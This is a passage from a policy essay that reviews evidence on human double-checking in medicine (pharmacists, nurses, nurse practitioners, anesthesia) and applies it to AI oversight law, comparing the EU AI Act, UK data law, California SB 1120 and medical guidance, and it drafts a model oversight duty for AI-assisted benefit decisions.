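This is a good result for human checking, and the task helps explain it. The pharmacist checks whether the package matches an order that specifies the drug, strength and amount. She doesn't have to decide whether the patient needs the drug. If the doctor ordered the wrong medicine, she can still correctly approve a package at this step because the technician filled it exactly as ordered.

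Checks of this kind also miss errors. *Relationship between incident types and impact on patients in drug name errors* covers 600 cases in which someone had prepared the wrong drug because of a similar name. Inspectors missed 66 (11%). They missed 9.2% of the mix-ups between drugs with similar effects, but 18.8% of those between drugs with different effects, which one would expect to be more dangerous. The true miss rate may be higher, because the data can't include mix-ups that no one noticed.

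Seeding the work with known errors avoids that problem. A panel of pharmacists invented patients whose prescriptions contained mistakes, and *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* used them to test 57 hospital pharmacies. It measured separately whether staff detected each error and whether they handled it correctly, which are the factors *d* and *a* in the capture formula. A pharmacist might do the first without the second, for example by noticing an excessive dose but accepting a poor explanation for it. The study also shows that a country can run this kind of test across many hospitals without putting real patients at risk.

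### Two nurses and one medicine

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. In principle this is a strong safeguard, because the second nurse works out the dose independently and an error reaches the patient only if both nurses make the same mistake.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied double-checking on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses and noted how each check took place. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

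| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that got a double-check | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to none | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

Where the hospital required a double-check, nurses nearly always did one, but double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%) received an independent check. In almost all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for instance by holding up the syringe and saying "two milliliters, right?"

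This study shows that a second signature can be required, and almost always given, without anyone making a second judgment. People sometimes take it as proof that double-checking doesn't work, but it included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checking works.

The optional checks look more useful, perhaps because a nurse who asks for help usually has a specific doubt, so her colleague knows where to look. Alternatively, careful nurses may ask for more checks and would have made fewer errors anyway. The two odds ratios are also close enough that chance could explain the gap, so this is at best weak evidence that optional checks work better than compulsory ones.

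Simulations suggest that a double-check can miss an error even when it covers the step that went wrong. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and still passed it. An ordinary ward would probably do better, because treating a collapsed child is one of the worst settings for careful checking.

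*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a calmer exercise in which researchers planted hazards such as an expired drug and a mismatched wristband. Participants typically found or avoided six of the eight hazards, but completed only one of the seven steps of a proper double-check. Only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten double-checks and how hospitals have tried to improve them. Common reasons included interruptions, a heavy workload and having no second nurse nearby. Some nurses also thought the risk was too low to justify the trouble. Zhao and colleagues add that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful.

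They still consider the evidence insufficient on the main question of whether double-checking reduces errors. An earlier review they cite found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

### When the law stops requiring a supervisor

Studies mostly don't show that patients do worse in states that let nurse practitioners work without a physician, though they might be expected to if supervision prevents many errors. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) summarize the findings as varied and somewhat mixed. One study found that people used more care after states loosened their rules, with some evidence of better quality. Another found better access and better outcomes in mental health.

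But these studies test a legal requirement, and dropping it may change very little in the clinic. If a physician had been signing a nurse practitioner's charts unread, ending the arrangement removes only the signature. A physician and nurse practitioner who had been reviewing difficult cases together every week may well continue without the requirement. In either case, patients' results would stay much the same, and the study couldn't show whether good supervision is worth having.

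Such laws also affect how many people get care at all, so a state's residents could be healthier despite slightly more errors per visit. Legislatures are right to measure residents' overall health, but it doesn't show how many errors supervisors catch.

Comparing individual clinicians brings a different difficulty. Clinics tend to send simpler cases to nurse practitioners, which can make them look safer than physicians even when they are not. In this invented example, each group sees 1,000 patients:

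| | Nurse practitioners | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 900, of which 1.2% go badly | 500, of which 1% go badly |
| Complex cases | 100, of which 12% go badly | 500, of which 10% go badly |
| All cases | 2.3% go badly | 5.5% go badly |

The nurse practitioners do worse than the physicians with both kinds of patient, yet their overall rate is less than half the physicians'. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but a medical record may not show that a patient looked gray and frightened when she arrived.

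Chan and Chen avoided this problem by studying emergency departments in the Veterans Health Administration, the federal health system for former soldiers, which began letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision in December 2016. They compared patients who came to the same department at similar times, when different numbers of nurse practitioners happened to be on duty. Patients can't time their arrival to match the staffing, so the groups should be equally sick, and their recorded characteristics were well balanced.

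Across 1.1 million visits, being treated by a nurse practitioner lengthened a patient's stay by 11% and raised the cost of emergency care by 7%. It also raised preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days by 20% relative to the average. Deaths did not differ significantly, though small effects in either direction could not be ruled out. When Chan and Chen simply compared the two groups' patients, the nurse practitioners appeared to do better on cost and preventable admissions, as in the invented example.

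The gap between nurse practitioners and physicians in length of stay and cost was smaller for patients with less severe illness and fewer other conditions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time, and the spread within each profession was much larger than the average difference between them. A law that requires supervision of every nurse practitioner and no physician therefore ignores most of the variation in performance. Entrustment, which judges each person task by task, is better suited to this variation.

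The physicians' and nurses' organizations disagree about what the study shows. The AMA's *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* presents it as evidence on nurse practitioners with full practice authority, which the AMA has long opposed. Jennifer Schmitz, then president of the Emergency Nurses Association, objected to the study's methodology and said that its implication "minimizes the important role" of advanced practice nurses. Her statement, quoted in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, also cited the staffing crisis in emergency departments and called for better cooperation between the professions.

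The AMA's argument is the more convincing one for complex emergencies, where this study is much stronger than any earlier evidence. The study's result doesn't generalize well to the rest of nurse practitioners' work. Only about 4% of them work in emergency care, while around a third work in primary care. The older trials, mostly in primary care, generally found no difference between nurse practitioners and physicians, although Chan and Chen note that many were too small to detect one.

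Neither side can use the study to settle whether nurse practitioners need supervision, because it compares them with physicians and includes no supervised nurse practitioners. A 2025 study by Currie and Zhang covers the same federal system's primary care clinics at a time when most nurse practitioners and physician assistants had to work under supervision. They may have done no worse than physicians. Supervision could explain this result, but the setting could explain it equally well, because primary care is where the difference between the groups ought to be smallest.

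Chan and Chen report that nurse practitioners' patients did no better on shifts with better physicians. They should have done better if the nurse practitioners had been getting useful help from the physicians around them. Informal supervision by a good physician nearby apparently isn't enough if no one is responsible for checking the work.

Studies of anesthesia are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Many hospitals keep a supervising physician for nurse anesthetists even where the state has opted out of Medicare's supervision requirement. Nurse anesthetists who work without supervision are often in small rural hospitals that send their sickest patients elsewhere. Comparing deaths between states or hospitals is therefore weak evidence of how much the physician contributes.

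The December 2025 study *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* looked at trainees instead. It reports that about 0.1% of operations at one center involved a recorded medication error, and that none caused permanent harm. The risk was markedly higher when a resident or intern gave the anesthetic under an attending's supervision than when an attending gave it alone. Supervision evidently didn't bring trainees up to their supervisors' standard. The study can't show how many more errors the trainees would have made unsupervised, and part of the difference may come from reporting, since a case with two anesthesia clinicians has more people who could report a mistake.

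### What the better checks have in common

The evidence is strongest for independent review, in which the reviewer doesn't see the first judgment. Radiologists who read scans without seeing the first report disagreed with it far more often than those who had seen it. Westbrook and colleagues found little measurable benefit when nurses checked each other's doses already knowing the answer. The evidence is fairly good that independent reviewers raise more disagreements, but no trial has shown that patients do better as a result. A second opinion can even make a good answer worse, as happened in Google's g-AMIE trial.

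Checks also seem to work better when the reviewer has something definite to compare. The pharmacist who caught 79% of errors was matching a dose to an order, while the attendings in Finn's trial were listening to rounds for anything that might be wrong. These studies are very different, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The g-AMIE supervisors showed the same pattern within a single trial, as they could reliably correct details against the transcript but not improve the diagnosis.

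Another approach is to check only the riskiest work. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for nurses, and a review of 46 articles on double reading in radiology suggests reserving double reading for selected high-risk examinations. But *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything.

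That result probably reflects differences between the units more than the effect of the policy. If leaving ordinary drugs unchecked had caused the additional errors, units with no double-check at all should also have reported more errors than those that checked everything, but they did not report significantly more. Units that had already had many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or may have answered the survey more honestly. Targeting is still a reasonable policy, but its support comes mainly from experts' judgment and arithmetic.

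The evidence for feedback is weaker than its popularity suggests. In Weinberg's study, residents received an average of more than 2,700 scores each before graduating, and major discrepancies fell from 1.8% in the first year of night work to 1.5% in the third, but practice alone might explain that drop. Zhao and colleagues found that education combined with feedback got nurses to do more of the required double-checks, but few studies counted errors. The Brazilian intensive care units held monthly feedback meetings, but patients' stays did not get shorter.

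Lack of time clearly leads people to skip or rush checks. Whether giving reviewers more time helps them catch more errors is less certain, but the higher complication rates among patients whose anesthesiologists covered more rooms suggest that it does. The nurses in Westbrook's study spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each double-check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At that pace, a second nurse who did nothing else could check about nine doses an hour.

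## Writing supervision into AI oversight law

The checks that worked best in medicine were specific about what the reviewer had to do. Laws on AI are usually vaguer. Many contain an oversight mandate, a rule that a human must review, approve or be able to stop what an AI system does, but few specify how much the reviewer must read or how many cases one reviewer may handle.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many diagnostic tools and AI that helps public authorities decide who gets benefits. Article 14 sets requirements for providers, the companies that develop a system, and Article 26 does so for deployers, the organizations that use it.

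The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

An overseer could do all of these things, but nothing in the list requires her to open a particular case, so the article resembles the loosest level of residency supervision.

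The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. The explicit requirement for separate checks is valuable, since nurses' compulsory double-checks were almost never independent. However, EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

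The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. But the article lets them organize their own resources, so a hospital can decide how many cases each overseer gets.

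Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, but they question placing the duty on the provider, because the bias appears among the deployer's staff and depends partly on how the deployer organizes their work. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to prove that an official wrongly deferred to the AI, a regulator has to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan also suggests that awareness of the bias may not help much.

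These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as benefit decisions, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

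One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official "harmonised standard" can presume it complies with the matching part of the act, but by October only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared.

Once the duties apply, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*. They also cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the act.

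### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is "solely" automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organization must tell them about it and let them make representations, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

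The act barely explains "meaningful", although a minister may define it in regulations. The data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed an interpretation in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, a trained person with authority to change the outcome must consider the relevant data before each decision takes effect, so spot checks don't count. The organization should also record how that person was involved. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

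The draft sets a stricter standard than many organizations follow. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved.

The same act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision that an official could have looked at but never did would apparently not count as entirely automated.

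Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that under the ordinary rules, the extra rights disappear once a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced her. Someone whose claim was refused by an official after a short review may therefore have fewer rights under data law than someone refused by a computer alone. A British benefit claimant can still appeal under social security law, but people refused a job or a loan may have no such appeal.

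For decisions by public authorities, Huq would fill the gap with the older duty to make reasonable inquiries. In the *Tameside* case, an education minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted the council could select pupils in time if it kept the schools, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he hadn't established whether it could manage without the teachers' help. The court found that he had not informed himself adequately. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI should likewise make reasonable inquiries into whether it is suitable and reliable.

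The argument is sensible, but the duty is a weak form of supervision. Courts let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew.

Regulators probably find it easier to punish a company for having no human review than for having a reviewer who doesn't pay attention. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. If an employee had clicked "confirm" for each deactivation, the Dutch authority would have had to show that the clicks weren't real decisions.

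### Insurers and the medical profession

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is closer to a clinical rule. An insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the specific clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. A doctor who signed denials as fast as Cigna's doctors did, according to ProPublica, could hardly comply. But the law doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, so an insurer could still allow its doctors only a minute per claim.

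Other states have similar laws. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and lets its insurance commissioner audit how insurers use these systems.

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this guidance, a physician is ultimately responsible for how she uses AI, and she violates her professional duties if she fails to apply human judgment to any of its output. State boards can discipline her but don't regulate the tool. The guidance is advisory, so each board decides whether to follow it.

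The guidance on documentation could encourage physicians to defer to the AI. A physician who departs from the AI's advice should document her reasons, while one who follows it should "be prepared to provide a rationale", which sounds like less work. In both cases the record should also reflect how the physician used the output, but a busy one may still find it quicker to agree.

The guidance is hard to apply to an AI that works without a physician. In 2026, the FSMB announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, especially for AI with little or no direct physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*).

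The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) is more general. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgment and the responsible use of technology. It calls for physicians to help define "where human oversight remains essential" but doesn't specify where that is. It does recognize that oversight depends on physicians keeping their independent expertise, a point the other rules largely neglect.

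The table compares these texts with the parts of a clinical regime.

| Part of a clinical regime | EU AI Act | UK data law and draft guidance | California SB 1120 | FSMB guidance | AMA framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named supervisor | Deployer assigns people | No | A licensed clinician decides | The physician using the AI | Physicians in general |
| Required competence | Yes, in general terms | Training (draft) | Yes, in the clinical issue | Must understand the tool | Training, in general terms |
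| Defined scope | The provider's intended purpose | Limits on sensitive data | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | No | Physicians help define it |
| Case limit | No | No | No | No | No |
| Minimum review | Only for biometric matches | Every decision, if it is to count as human (draft) | Every medical-necessity denial | Judgment on every output | No |
| Audit | Monitoring and logs, no second review | No | Tool open to inspection | Tools should be auditable | Evaluation, no method |
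| Power to stop | Override and stop button | Authority to change the decision (draft) | Clinician makes the decision | Physician may reject advice | Physicians intervene for individual patients |
| Sanction | Fines | Fines | Regulator's penalties | Discipline by state boards | No |

None of the five laws limits a reviewer's caseload or requires anyone to re-examine a sample of finished decisions. The EU AI Act covers the most parts of supervision but requires almost no review of individual cases. SB 1120 requires a real review of every denial, but an insurer can make that impossible by giving its doctors too many cases.

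### Green's critique and the replies

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies assign to them. Second, as a result, the policies give governments false confidence in adopting faulty or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has cited human involvement as a key safeguard in its automated detection of benefit fraud. If the reviewers rarely catch errors, that safeguard gives claimants little protection.

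Michigan's experience with unemployment benefits partly supports him. In the 2010s the state used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that a later review found that 85% of the 40,195 accusations the computer made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved a human in some way. The humans may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't credit them with the whole improvement. But even with human involvement as a safeguard, the state wrongly accused almost 10,000 people.

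One reply is that Green's first claim is too broad. People are poor at some oversight tasks and fairly good at others, such as checking doses against orders or details against a transcript. A law could assign reviewers the tasks they do well. This reply answers only part of the objection, because most mandates don't distinguish between tasks.

Another reply, which Green himself favors, is to test the oversight before relying on it. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and to back any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system. The evidence requirement would rule out much of current practice. Public approval seems less useful, since voters could approve a bad system as readily as an agency could.

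*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to empirical studies. With a checklist, an inspector confirms, for instance, that the system has a stop button and its users have had training. In an empirical study, researchers measure whether the oversight works. Michigan's reviewers would probably have passed a checklist inspection, but an empirical study could have shown that their oversight was failing, because someone would have had to compare their decisions with correct ones.

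Laux had earlier proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with limited terms of office, collective decisions and review by courts. All of this costs money, and a small agency may decide that supervised AI is no cheaper than employing caseworkers, which would be useful to know before buying the system.

### A model duty for benefit claims

Suppose an agency uses AI to help decide claims for a disability benefit. It receives 3,000 claims a day, and the AI recommends refusing 1,000 of them. The law could impose this duty:

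1. The system may approve a claim. Only a caseworker may refuse, reduce, delay or stop a payment, or demand money back.
2. The agency names the caseworker responsible for each of these decisions and a senior official responsible for the system. Both must pass an outside body's examination.
3. The caseworker reads the evidence and records a provisional decision before she sees the system's recommendation. She then gives reasons for her final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system.
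4. A regulator sets the maximum number of cases a caseworker may decide in a day, based on how long careful work takes.
5. For each type of claim, caseworkers review all the system's approvals until it passes a published test. A significant update restarts the test.
6. Each month an independent auditor decides a random sample of claims afresh, without seeing the outcomes, and places claims with known errors in caseworkers' queues.
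7. The senior official or the auditor suspends the system for any type of claim in which errors exceed a published limit. When they find an error that may have recurred, the agency searches past decisions for it and corrects them.
8. The agency tells every claimant that it used AI and lets her have a different caseworker decide again. A refusal that breaches clauses 1 to 4 has no effect, and the agency pays until it makes a proper decision.

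Clause 1 is a scope of practice that limits the AI's actions, like the ban on controlled substances in Utah's pilots. The payment system can enforce it by rejecting any refusal without a caseworker's entry. The clause also covers delay, as SB 1120 does, because the AI could otherwise stall a claim by asking for more documents instead of refusing it. The clause is weaker on approvals, because a claimant whose claim the AI wrongly approves may later owe money she has already spent. Requiring a caseworker to demand the repayment does not reduce what she owes.

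The names and examinations in clause 2 come from physicians' supervision agreements and licensing. They could make the caseworker a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame when a system she can't change fails. The agency should therefore pay for her mistakes, as a hospital pays for its employees' mistakes.

Clause 3 copies the independent second reading in radiology, but clause 1 undermines it. If only recommended refusals reach the caseworker, she knows what the AI recommended as soon as a claim appears in her queue. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in claims the AI recommends approving. With 250 of these a day, a fifth of her cases would be approvals, and she could still be right four times out of five by always guessing refusal. With 1,000, her guesses would be no better than chance, but the agency would need twice as many caseworkers.

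The second half of the clause adapts the FSMB's guidance on documentation and makes agreeing with the AI as much work as disagreeing. Caseworkers might respond with stock phrases or let another AI write the reasons.

The daily limit in clause 4 comes from the rule on cervical smears. If a careful review takes 20 minutes and a caseworker reviews for six hours a day, 1,000 refusals a day require 56 caseworkers. At five minutes each, they require only 14, so the agency will press the regulator for a shorter time. A simple count would also treat a two-page claim the same as a 200-page one, so caseworkers would hurry the long ones. The smear rules partly solve this by giving different weights to different kinds of slide.

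The staged release in clause 5 is the entrustment method that Utah is trying with Doctronic. The agency would find it easier to use because it has far more cases than Utah's pilot. If one type of claim accounts for 300 approvals a day, caseworkers could review 3,000 in ten working days. If they found no errors, and had missed none, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%. But the agency could define the types too broadly, so that a high error rate for a rare illness goes unnoticed among thousands of ordinary back injuries. It could also describe every update as minor.

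Clause 6 combines the smear laboratories' audits with the seeded errors that test airport screeners. If the auditor re-decides 400 claims and disagrees with 20 decisions, the agency's error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That is precise enough to detect a disaster like Michigan's but not a small rise in errors. An auditor who learned the rules from the agency may misread them in the same way, so she should compare her decisions with those of the tribunals that hear appeals.

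Clause 7 combines a hospital's power to withdraw privileges with the smear laboratories' search of earlier slides. It needs records that go back further than the six months of logs the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep. It also needs spare staff. Without the AI, caseworkers would have to handle all 3,000 claims, which would take 167 people instead of 56. An official who has let the other 111 go will be very reluctant to suspend the system, even if the law allows it.

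Clause 8's right to another caseworker resembles the Utah patient's right to ask for a physician. The clause 8 right applies whether or not a human signed the first decision, which closes the gap that Huq describes. Few people may use it, though. Cigna, for example, expected few patients to appeal its denials.

The sanction has no exact clinical model. A fine on a public agency mostly moves money between public budgets, and under the EU AI Act each member state decides how far authorities may fine public bodies. Making the agency pay the claimant until someone decides the claim properly puts the cost on the agency's budget and helps the person it wronged. The agency will sometimes pay people who don't qualify. Its managers will also be tempted to make the records look compliant, so the auditor should compare sign-offs with working hours rather than rely on the caseworkers' notes.

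### Where there is no profession

Most of the clinical rules depend on a profession to apply them. The FSMB's guidance relies entirely on the physician's license, because medical boards regulate licensed people, not tools. A benefits caseworker usually has no license, so only her employer can discipline her, and that employer may be the one telling her to work faster. A physician under the same pressure can answer that her board would punish her for signing charts she hasn't read, which gives her some protection against a bad instruction.

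Lawmakers can create part of this. They could set up a register of people qualified to review benefit decisions, with an independent body to examine them, hear complaints and protect those who refuse an excessive caseload. But a new register wouldn't immediately have what makes medical boards useful, such as experienced members, a record of past cases and colleagues who care about the profession's reputation. Accountants, lawyers and engineers already have bodies of this kind, so the clinical model should transfer more easily to AI used in their work than to AI that screens job applicants or benefit claims.

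The lack of an agreed standard of care is harder to fix. When a patient sues, other physicians can testify about what a careful doctor would have done. Benefit law has written criteria, and in simple cases, such as whether a claimant submitted a form on time, they are clearer than most medical guidelines. But two careful caseworkers may disagree about whether someone can wash without help on most days, and no later test result will show which was right. Tribunal rulings help, but they cover only people who appealed, whose claims may be unusual.

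A regulator could have several caseworkers and tribunal judges independently decide the same few hundred claims before it sets a pass mark for the AI. If they agree on 85% of the claims, it would make little sense to require the AI to match a caseworker 98% of the time. The regulator would also learn which criteria are too vague to apply consistently, and lawmakers could rewrite those before automating anything.

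In Europe, harmonised standards, which are still mostly unfinished, might eventually take over part of a profession's role. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that they refer to the latest research on automation bias, so that the expected level of care rises as the evidence improves.

A benefits agency also differs from a physician, who usually wants the same result as her patient. An agency saves money when it refuses a claim, as an insurer does, so its own supervisors have less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments. The model duty therefore requires an outsider to conduct the audits and treats refusals more strictly than approvals.

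New caseworkers also need a way to learn the job. Medicine has residency programs, and the AMA makes preserving clinical expertise one of the profession's responsibilities, but nobody has that responsibility for caseworkers. Today's staff learned by deciding thousands of claims, most of them routine. If the AI handles the routine approvals, their successors will see mainly difficult claims and claims the AI recommends refusing, and may have a poor sense of what an ordinary valid claim looks like. An agency could reserve some ordinary claims for trainees to decide without the AI, supervised by an experienced caseworker, but it would be paying people to do work that the AI can do more cheaply.
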